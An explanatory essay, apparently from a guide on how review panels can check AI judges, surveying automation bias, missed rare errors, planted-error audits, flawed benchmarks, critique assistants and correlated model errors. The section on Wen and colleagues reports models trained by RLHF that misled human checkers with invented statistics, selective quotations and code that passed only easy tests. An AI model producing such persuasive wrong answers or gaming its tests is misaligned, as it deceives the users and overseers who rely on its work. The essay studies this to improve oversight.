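*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that false AI markings misled experienced readers less often. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

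The finding of "no change" among the experts is weak evidence, because each group had 30 readings, probably from three people. But the task may also have been easier to check. An expert can look at the spot a false marking points to and reject the marking, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category sums up the whole image and gives the reader less to test.

Researchers have begun to run the same kind of experiment with language models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave radiology residents deliberately wrong estimates and counted a response as automation bias if it matched the wrong estimate. A panel that uses this measure should also have some reviewers work without AI estimates, because a few reviewers would make the same mistake unaided.

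### Rare errors

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

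*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments that found the effect even in professionals, including trained radiologists and American airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may not fully explain these rates, but targets in such work can have a prevalence as low as 0.3%.

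Drifting attention seems to be one cause of missed errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

This makes it risky for a panel to review answers in batches sorted by the judge's verdict. In the running example, the updated judge passed 380 of the 400 sampled answers and failed 20, and the panel rejected 19 of the passes and 13 of the fails. Suppose the reviewers had read the two groups separately and missed 30% of the bad answers among the passes, where they are rare, but 7% among the fails, where most answers are bad. There would then be about 27 bad answers among the passes and 14 among the fails, so the judge's specificity would be 34% instead of the measured 41%. The measured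 figure is too high because the reviewers mostly missed bad answers that the judge had wrongly passed. Shuffling the two batches together prevents this difference in miss rates, though reviewers could still miss errors in both groups.

The exact rates won't carry over. Finding a shape in a picture is a different task from checking an answer against a web page, and a rubric that requires reviewers to look up each date makes their attention less likely to drift. The direction of the effect probably will carry over, since a reviewer who has accepted 50 answers in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be fine.

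### Errors planted in scientific papers

Journal peer review is closer to a panel's work, because experts read long texts and look for many kinds of faults. In 2008, Schroter and colleagues published a test of reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and found, on average, between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* says 607 reviewers were asked to take part and the papers reported randomised trials.

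That is an average detection rate of 29% to 33%, but some reviewers found many more errors than others. For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. It would have been at most about 1.4 if every reviewer had been equally good and had spotted each error independently. A panel's organisers would benefit from finding out which of their reviewers catch the most errors.

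The detection rate also affects how a panel should combine its verdicts. If each of three reviewers independently spots an error 29% of the time, at least one of them spots it 64% of the time, but a majority does so only 20% of the time. A majority vote would therefore catch fewer of these errors than a single reviewer. When errors are hard to see, a panel should send every item that anyone flags to an adjudicator, who can dismiss false alarms. The real rate for at least one reviewer would be lower than 64%, because reviewers often overlook the same errors.

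*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another study, in which reviewers read a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors. 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions.

Peer reviewers have a broader job than most panel members. They advise an editor on whether to publish, and a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may see no point in listing the rest. A panel member with a rubric and the source material answers narrower questions and should catch more. The undergraduates who checked a language model's maths answers for Zhu and colleagues gave the wrong verdict about one time in six, even though wrong answers were common, making up half of those they checked.

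### Wrong answers that sound right

Detection also depends on who or what made the errors. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model that imitates people's judgments scores the answers. A wrong answer that people accept scores as well as a right one, so this training could make a chatbot more persuasive without making it more accurate.

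Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on small models. The models answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for their choice, and also wrote programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, checked the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students checked the programs. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the answers came from before or after the training.

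After the training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share that were correct hardly rose. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted, on questions the model got wrong both before and after the training, and the share of all their verdicts that were wrong.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All verdicts wrong, before and after |
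|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Random guessing would get 50% of verdicts wrong, so the readers did little better than chance even before the training. Three minutes was too little time for a passage of several thousand words. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

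The later wrong answers were harder to catch with quick checks. The arguments used invented statistics or misleading, selectively chosen quotations, and they contradicted themselves less often. The programs were harder to read, and some passed all of a student's three to five tests but failed many of the benchmark's tests. The training had rewarded such programs by giving full marks for passing the two easiest tests.

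*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) later cast doubt on how this result came about. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll went through the code and found that it had cut the passages in the reading task so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When they repeated the training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

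They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The cuts alone therefore can't explain the original result, and nobody has established which other change mattered.

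The re-examination covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human experiment. About a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text, but Fluri and colleagues would be surprised if that explained most of the effect in programming. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who stand by their claim. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

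The reply is a weak defence of the word "standard", since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. Still, people did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers, even if ordinary training would produce such models less often than the paper implies. So a panel that caught 80% of one chatbot's errors may catch fewer of its successor's, and the company should measure the rate again after a major update.

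### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers who already know about a systematic error correct for it in hiring and lending decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

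The researchers used these results to build two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" one took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" one ignored both. They then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs each. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair adviser and 477 had the generic one. Those with an adviser saw its grade for every characteristic, and the researchers told them whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

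The warning did not detectably change how closely the professionals followed the advice. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, it became a preference for men, and discrimination against Italians increased. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices equally in all three groups.

Yet participants didn't follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one.

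EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but whether oversight perpetuates discrimination depends on the comparison. The generic AI shifted choices against women compared with people deciding alone, but people probably reduced the discrimination compared with an AI deciding alone, because they overrode so much of its advice. They also overrode the fair AI, partly in favour of the kinds of applicants they preferred.

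A small bias of this kind is almost impossible for people to notice in their own choices. If every pair consisted of a man and a woman of equal merit, a professional who picked the man 55% of the time would choose an average of 6.6 men over 12 pairs, instead of 6. An 80% chance of distinguishing 55% from 50% at the usual level of statistical significance would require about 780 choices, or the records of 65 such professionals. An organisation could find the bias by pooling everyone's decisions, but not by asking staff whether they had noticed it.

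In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Without feedback, even a conscientious overseer can't learn which overrides were mistakes.

### Two test sets that experts had checked

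Experts can also approve the material used to judge AI systems and find out much later that it was faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a test that asks an AI system to fix real software bugs from written descriptions. Automated tests, which the system doesn't see, decide whether each fix is correct. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how the company worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 problems from an earlier version. Each problem had three independent reviewers, and OpenAI kept 500 problems.

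OpenAI ran the second review because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the review, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

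In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The original reviewers may have missed such flaws because a test looks reasonable to someone who has just read the fix it was written for. The later reviewers knew that a strong model kept failing these problems, so they had a reason to look harder.

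OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models failed them, so the 59.4% found to be flawed is not the error rate for all 500. But even if the other 362 were all sound, the 82 flawed problems would make up 16.4% of the set. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were invalid. If nobody could solve the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

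Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, which revealed that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the nearly impossible problems, and in one case its reasoning referred to later release notes that gave away a name the tests required. An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too lenient, because a wrong fix that passes them isn't recorded as a failure.

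OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later reviewed SWE-bench Pro, found about 30% of its tasks flawed and withdrew the recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so checking one properly is expensive. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the set. In June, Epoch published a corrected version, whose changes Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists:

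| | Before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The 42% includes every problem that Epoch corrected or removed, and some of those corrections may have been minor, but it is still a very high figure for a set that experts had vetted. Epoch had to remove 14% of the problems in the hardest tier, compared with under 2% of the others, although the hardest tier did not have more errors than the rest.

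Until the correction, a model could lose marks for a right answer, and nobody could tell from the score. A panel that marks answers against a reference faces the same risk, so it should recheck any item on which several good systems give the same "wrong" answer.

### Seeded errors and repeat ratings

A company can measure how many errors its panel misses by planting some. Suppose it takes 20 answers that experts have confirmed as correct, changes one fact in each, such as a deadline, and mixes them into the next 400 answers for review. The reviewers know that some answers contain planted errors, but not which ones. If they catch 14 of the 20, their detection rate is 70%.

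If the panel rejects 32 of the 400 real answers and catches real errors at the same 70% rate, there are about 32/0.70 = 46 bad answers. With only 20 seeds, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 48% to 85%, which puts the number of bad answers between 37 and 66, even before allowing for chance in the sample. With 100 seeds and 70 catches, the range narrows to between 41 and 53. The company can collect 100 seeds over several weeks.

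The calculation also assumes that all 32 rejections were right. To test that, the company should include answers that experts have confirmed as good and count how many the panel rejects. If the panel rejects 2% of good answers, the formula for correcting a judge's pass rate also works for the panel's rejections, and the estimated share of bad answers is

$$\frac{\text{share rejected} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{0.08 - 0.02}{0.70 - 0.02} \approx 8.8\%$$

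That is 35 bad answers instead of 46. Even a 2% false alarm rate makes a large difference because good answers far outnumber bad ones.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the company plants only crude mistakes, the panel will look better than it is, so past errors that reviewers missed make good templates. Planted errors must also be rare, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. A training test in which half the answers are bad could therefore overstate the panel's performance. Planted errors also can't be used to measure how well the panel catches kinds of error that the people who wrote them hadn't thought of.

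The company can also test whether the panel notices patterns. It could seed the same mistake in 15 answers about one grant, spread them among ten reviewers, and see whether the panel's report mentions the grant. A panel may catch most of the 15 errors and still fail this test because nobody connected them. In any test, the company has to remove the seeded cases before it calculates anything or sends data to a training team.

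Repeat ratings measure something else. If a reviewer rates 40 old answers again a month later and changes the verdict on six, that is 15%. A reviewer who makes a random slip on 8% of readings would change about this many, since

$$2 \times 0.08 \times 0.92 \approx 0.147$$

Having the same person repeat a review can't reveal an error they make both times, but a second reviewer can help. Suppose one reviewer finds 24 bad answers, another independently finds 20 in the same sample, and 15 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 15 of the first one's 24, or 62.5%, which suggests a total of 20/0.625 = 32 bad answers. Together they found 29, so about three remain. If some bad answers are hard for both reviewers to spot, more than three will remain.

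### Testing the remedies

Some obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried against the low-prevalence effect. Having two people search together did not help, nor did forcing searchers to slow down. Inserting a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback among the ordinary trials helped searchers find more rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

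A panel could copy this by starting each session with ten practice answers, half of them bad, and immediately telling reviewers what they missed. It should keep the practice answers separate from the seeds it uses for measurement. The extra false alarms matter less if an adjudicator rereads every rejection, though the adjudicator's time also costs money.

Incentives can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation and false feedback also make people less likely to miss rare targets, but few panels could give reviewers false feedback for long without losing their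 trust.

Financial incentives have not been enough to ensure that reviewers catch errors in harder tasks. Wen and colleagues paid for correct verdicts, and the Joint Research Centre paid professionals according to how their chosen applicants performed. A company that offers a bonus for each seeded error a reviewer catches also has to deduct something for false alarms, because otherwise reviewers could earn the most by rejecting everything.

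The evidence that training improves reviewing is weak. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled four trials with 616 journal reviewers and found no overall effect on the quality of reviews. The trials tested workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback from editors. Their results varied widely, so a modest benefit is still possible. A panel's training can also be more specific, by showing reviewers the errors they missed.

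Wolfe's seven changes did not include breaks, workload limits or rotation between tasks. Breaks could plausibly help if mind wandering causes many of the misses, and a company can test this on its own panel. It could give reviewers a break every half hour in some weeks and not in others, in random order, and compare how many seeded errors they catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, it would need about 290 seeds under each arrangement, which would take 29 weeks at 20 seeds a week. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 90% would need only about 30 seeds under each, or three weeks.

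The same seeds can help test whether a workload limit is worthwhile. If reviewers catch 80% of seeds in the first hour and 60% in the fourth, they would find more errors in the same number of paid hours by working shorter shifts. Rotation is harder to evaluate this way because it can also keep reviewers from noticing patterns. A reviewer who moves to a new topic every week may stay more alert but sees too few answers about any one grant to notice that the judge repeatedly misrates them.

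## AI assistance for the reviewers

Breaks and practice can keep reviewers alert, but they don't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error or the time to look for it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced programmers, paid by OpenAI to review code that ChatGPT had written, took a median of about 50 minutes per piece. They still missed many bugs, partly because some didn't know the software libraries the code used. At that pace, a panel would need about 333 hours to read 400 answers.

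An automated judge may be competent with those libraries and reads each piece in seconds, so the panel can end up less able than the system it checks. One response is to give the reviewers their own AI assistant.

### What an assistant can do

The simplest assistant flags cases where several models disagree and shows where they differ. If two models give 31 March as the deadline for a heating grant and a third gives 30 April, the reviewer knows to look up the date.

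An assistant can also break a long answer into claims that a reviewer can check one at a time, such as the income limit, the deadline and the application address. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, splitting human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals into 2,960 single criticisms. Scientists from the matching field judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours on this, or nearly ten minutes per criticism, so splitting the material makes the work clearer but not necessarily quick.

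AI agents can do some of the checking too. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes agents that extracted the main claims from 168 machine-learning papers and reran the experiments where they could. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34. Some failures may be due to the agents' own errors, so a failed check is only a reason for a person to look. A list of claims taken from a chatbot's answer also can't include anything the answer left out, such as a deadline.

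A critique argues that a particular passage is wrong. In a debate, one assistant defends the answer, another attacks it, and the reviewer decides. The hope is that a false claim is hard to defend when an opponent can point to the flaw. McAleese and colleagues cite experiments in which debate helped people judge answers to reading questions, but most of those experiments used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read.

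When most answers are good, the attacking assistant in a debate usually has to argue a false case. If 92% of the chatbot's answers are acceptable, reviewers have to reject false objections for 92% of answers. People accepted many well-argued wrong answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, so reviewers may also accept well-argued false objections.

### Three models and two panels of doctors

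*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, first published in April 2026) compared AI and human scoring on 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Specialists worked in pairs, studying each case separately and then agreeing on a diagnosis. These pairs, the first panel, also scored 330 other diagnoses, 300 by language models and 30 by the doctors on the ward, against their own. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis (the conditions worth considering at admission), the clinical reasoning and patient safety.

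Three models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored 3,334 diagnoses of the same cases, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The models received the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning as a reference. A second panel of doctors re-scored 30 of the AI diagnoses using the same information as the models. The comparison with people therefore uses 330 diagnoses for the first panel and 30 for the second, out of 3,334.

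| | Models: points below first panel | Second panel: points below first panel | Models: rank correlation with first panel | Second panel: rank correlation with first panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The models were about a point too strict on a five-point scale, but their ranking of the diagnoses was closer to the first panel's than the second panel's was. The second panel's correlations are very uncertain, and the one for diagnosis could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.67. On the 30 diagnoses that both had scored, the models' ranking was still closer to the first panel's in at least three quarters of the simulated resamples.

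Rouillard and colleagues then calibrated the models with isotonic regression, which maps each model score to the panel score that usually goes with it, without ever mapping a higher model score to a lower panel score. On diagnoses held out of the fitting, the average gap disappeared and the typical error on patient safety (the root mean squared error) fell from 1.7 points to 1.3. The rank correlations barely changed, because calibration rescales the scores without improving the order of the cases.

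The calibrated models ranked eight AI systems much as the first panel did (Kendall's tau of 0.82), but they are less reliable on individual patients. Their rank correlations after calibration were 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.51 for safety. If these are treated as ordinary correlations, each doctor's score used with the models would be worth about 1.8 doctors' scores alone for diagnosis and 1.35 for safety.

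### Severe errors in the hospital study

Rouillard and colleagues also counted severe errors, meaning cases where the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another rater scored it at least three points higher. The three models together made this error on 4.2% of the diagnoses that the first panel had scored 1 or 2, and the second panel made it on 16.7%. These percentages fit 4 out of 95 diagnoses for the models and 2 out of 12 for the doctors on the second panel. Two out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 48%. Rouillard and colleagues estimate a 96% probability that the models' true rate is lower than the second panel's.

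A strict rater has an advantage on this measure, since a rater who called every diagnosis dangerous would make no severe errors. The 4.2% comes from the uncalibrated scores, which were almost a point too low on safety. Calibration raises the scores, so the 4.2% may not apply to a hospital that uses the calibrated ones.

Some of the severe errors weren't the models' fault. In one case, the first panel marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, but the diagnosis had included it. In another, the danger depended on the patient being young, and the models hadn't received the patient's age.

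The study also used the models to choose cases for the doctors. AI systems diagnosed the patients, and the three judges scored those diagnoses against the ward's. When every AI system scored badly on a case, either they were all wrong or the ward was, so the researchers sent the case to the first panel. They chose 54% of the panel's 300 cases this way. The panel disagreed with the ward's diagnosis in 137 of the 300, and it disagreed more often when the safety score was lower.

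That is a sensible use of specialists' time. But the researchers picked more than half of the 300 cases for looking doubtful, so 137 out of 300 isn't the ward's general error rate. The method also misses any patient for whom the ward and the AI systems made the same mistake.

### OpenAI's critique models

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, an early critique model. Programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to write critiques that would get high ratings.

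Programmers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The model also caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, but it invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Catching more real bugs went together with inventing more, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one.

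In another test, programmers started from the model's draft critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They found more problems than people working alone and invented fewer than the model working alone. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. This suggests they were better at rejecting bad suggestions than at looking for what the model had missed, perhaps because the draft had anchored them.

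OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique found a substantial fault 24% of the time. When second reviewers rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The difference combines two effects, because the critic both selected answers that seemed faulty and gave the reviewer a critique that could influence the rating. Showing some reviewers the flagged answers without the critique would separate the two.

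The other 76% of the critic's reports didn't reveal a substantial fault. When most answers are good, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose an assistant flags 90% of bad answers and 15% of good ones. Among 400 answers, 32 of them bad, it will flag about 29 bad answers and 55 good ones, so reviewers will spend most of their time on false alarms. If they believe one false alarm in ten, they will reject five or six good answers.

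### Help that improves a review and help that misleads

AI feedback can make reviewers write more. PCtipp's *KI beurteilt wissenschaftliche Arbeiten besser* describes a system in which five language models comment on scientific peer reviewers' reports. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reports, and the revised reports were typically 80 words longer than those of a control group. Experts who didn't know which reports had received AI feedback found the revised ones clearer and more informative. These results don't show whether the reviewers found more errors in the papers.

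Bad help can do much more damage. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians made decisions about written neurological intensive-care cases with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 noticed the manipulation. Ordinary assistants aren't deliberately steered towards harmful advice, so the 49.4% is closer to a worst case. Still, the preprint gives panels a reason to worry about assistants that confidently present wrong advice.

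### When the assistant shares the judge's blind spots

The main objection to AI assistance is that the assistant may be wrong about the same things as the judge. Both are usually language models trained on much the same text. If last year's deadline appears on many web pages and this year's on only one, both may accept an answer that gives last year's.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models share their mistakes. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. An earlier measure, error consistency, corrects for this with the formula for kappa, counting two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 85% of cases. If instead both are wrong on 6% of cases and exactly one is wrong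 on 4%, they agree on 96%, and their error consistency is about 0.73. The paper refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by taking each model's confidence into account.

They then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions, without reference answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41%). Using a different model from the one under test therefore isn't enough to avoid this bias if the two make similar mistakes.

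Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models shared more errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Later studies have found similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By the formula for clustered cases, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1.

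*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model at 90.5%. Weaker models in the group may account for some of that gap, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, and a majority vote misses the correct answer when more models choose the same wrong one.

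The hospital study, which used three models from different companies, has the same problem on a small scale. At least one model made a severe error on eight of the 95 dangerous diagnoses, and at least two did so on five of those eight. If the models had erred independently at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to make a severe error on fewer than one of the 95 diagnoses.

### A worked example of shared errors

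Suppose a judge wrongly passes 200 of 1,000 bad answers, and the assistant also misses 200 of the 1,000. Reviewers working alone would catch 70% of the answers the judge wrongly passed. With the assistant, they catch every bad answer it flags but only half of those it doesn't, because they read those less carefully.

| Of the 200 bad answers the judge passed | Independent errors | Half of each system's misses come from a shared blind spot | Identical errors |
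|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant flags | 160 | 89 | 0 |
| Reviewers catch without the assistant | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Reviewers catch with the assistant | 180 | 144 | 100 |

An assistant with independent errors cuts the number of missed answers from 60 to 20. With the half-shared errors, the benefit almost disappears. An assistant with the judge's exact errors makes the panel worse than it was without help, because its silence reassures reviewers about the very answers they need to question. (The drop from 70% to 50% is an assumption, and a panel could measure its own.)

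The assistant catches 80% of all bad answers in every column, so a company that tested it only on a general set of bad answers would see no difference between the three. The company should test the assistant separately on errors the judge is known to have missed, where the detection rates would be 80%, 44% and zero.

### Reducing the dependence

Defenders of AI assistance reply that a company can choose an assistant that differs from the judge. Goel and colleagues' results support choosing one whose mistakes overlap less with the judge's, and a company can measure that overlap. Buying from another vendor is a poor substitute for measuring it, given the shared errors in the hospital study.

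Tools probably help more. An assistant that fetches the official grant page and compares the dates doesn't depend on what it learned in training, though it will still fail if the page is out of date. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus among models. A trusted reference may also reduce favouritism. Unlike Goel and colleagues' judges, the three models in the hospital study had a reference, the first panel's diagnosis, and they showed no detectable preference for diagnoses from their own companies' models.

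Human reviewers can raise problems that AI reviewers miss. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers on only 3.1%. The study must count overlap strictly, since it also reports that one human reviewer covers 25.8% of another's points. Scalene (2026), a newsletter on peer review, describes a study in which AI and human reviewers largely found different problems. If most of the criticisms are sound, a person and a model together will find more problems than two models would, though low overlap can also come from careless reviewing.

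A panel keeps this benefit only if its reviewers do some of their work without the assistant. Reviewers can record a verdict before they open the assistant's critique, and the company can give a random share of cases to reviewers who never see one. If the unassisted reviewers keep finding a kind of error that the assisted ones miss, the assistant fails to detect that kind of error.

### Why preferring a review doesn't show that it found more errors

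In 2026, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI and human reviews of scholarly articles. Inside Higher Ed reports that they had Claude Opus write a matching review for each of 134 reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays people to review drafts. GPT-5.5 picked the AI review as better in every pair. Three former journal editors each judged the same ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, which fits 26 of 30 judgments.

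Wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result, because King had expected to find a justification for human reviewing and the result was awkward for a service that he and Worthington help run. There were only ten pairs, but a result this lopsided is unlikely to be chance.

The editors' preference is harder to interpret. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the editors and GPT-5.5 judged the reviews without seeing the articles. If that is right, they could judge whether a criticism was clear, specific and plausible, but not whether it was true. Suppose one review contains twelve polished criticisms, three of them based on a misreading, and omits a fatal flaw in the statistics. Another consists of two blunt paragraphs about that flaw. An editor without the article could reasonably prefer the first. Musgrave also notes that AI systems tend to prefer AI-written text, which makes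 GPT-5.5's perfect score weak evidence.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each paper's reviews to scientists who knew its field. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

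The AI's higher score on the combined measure, 60% against 48%, doesn't show that it found more faults. The AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. If the combined measure is roughly the share of good criticisms, that works out to about 2.5 good criticisms per AI review (60% of 4.2) and 4.2 per human review (48% of 8.8). This comparison is rough because the averages cover all the reviewers in the study.

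Planted errors give a more direct test. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a preprint in which Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California ran 15 language models on the papers with planted errors from the 2008 BMJ test. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, and the weakest model found more than half. The original human reviewers found 27%, according to the preprint. The old papers may have been in the models' training data, but the best results were just as high on 58 clinical trials published in 2026.

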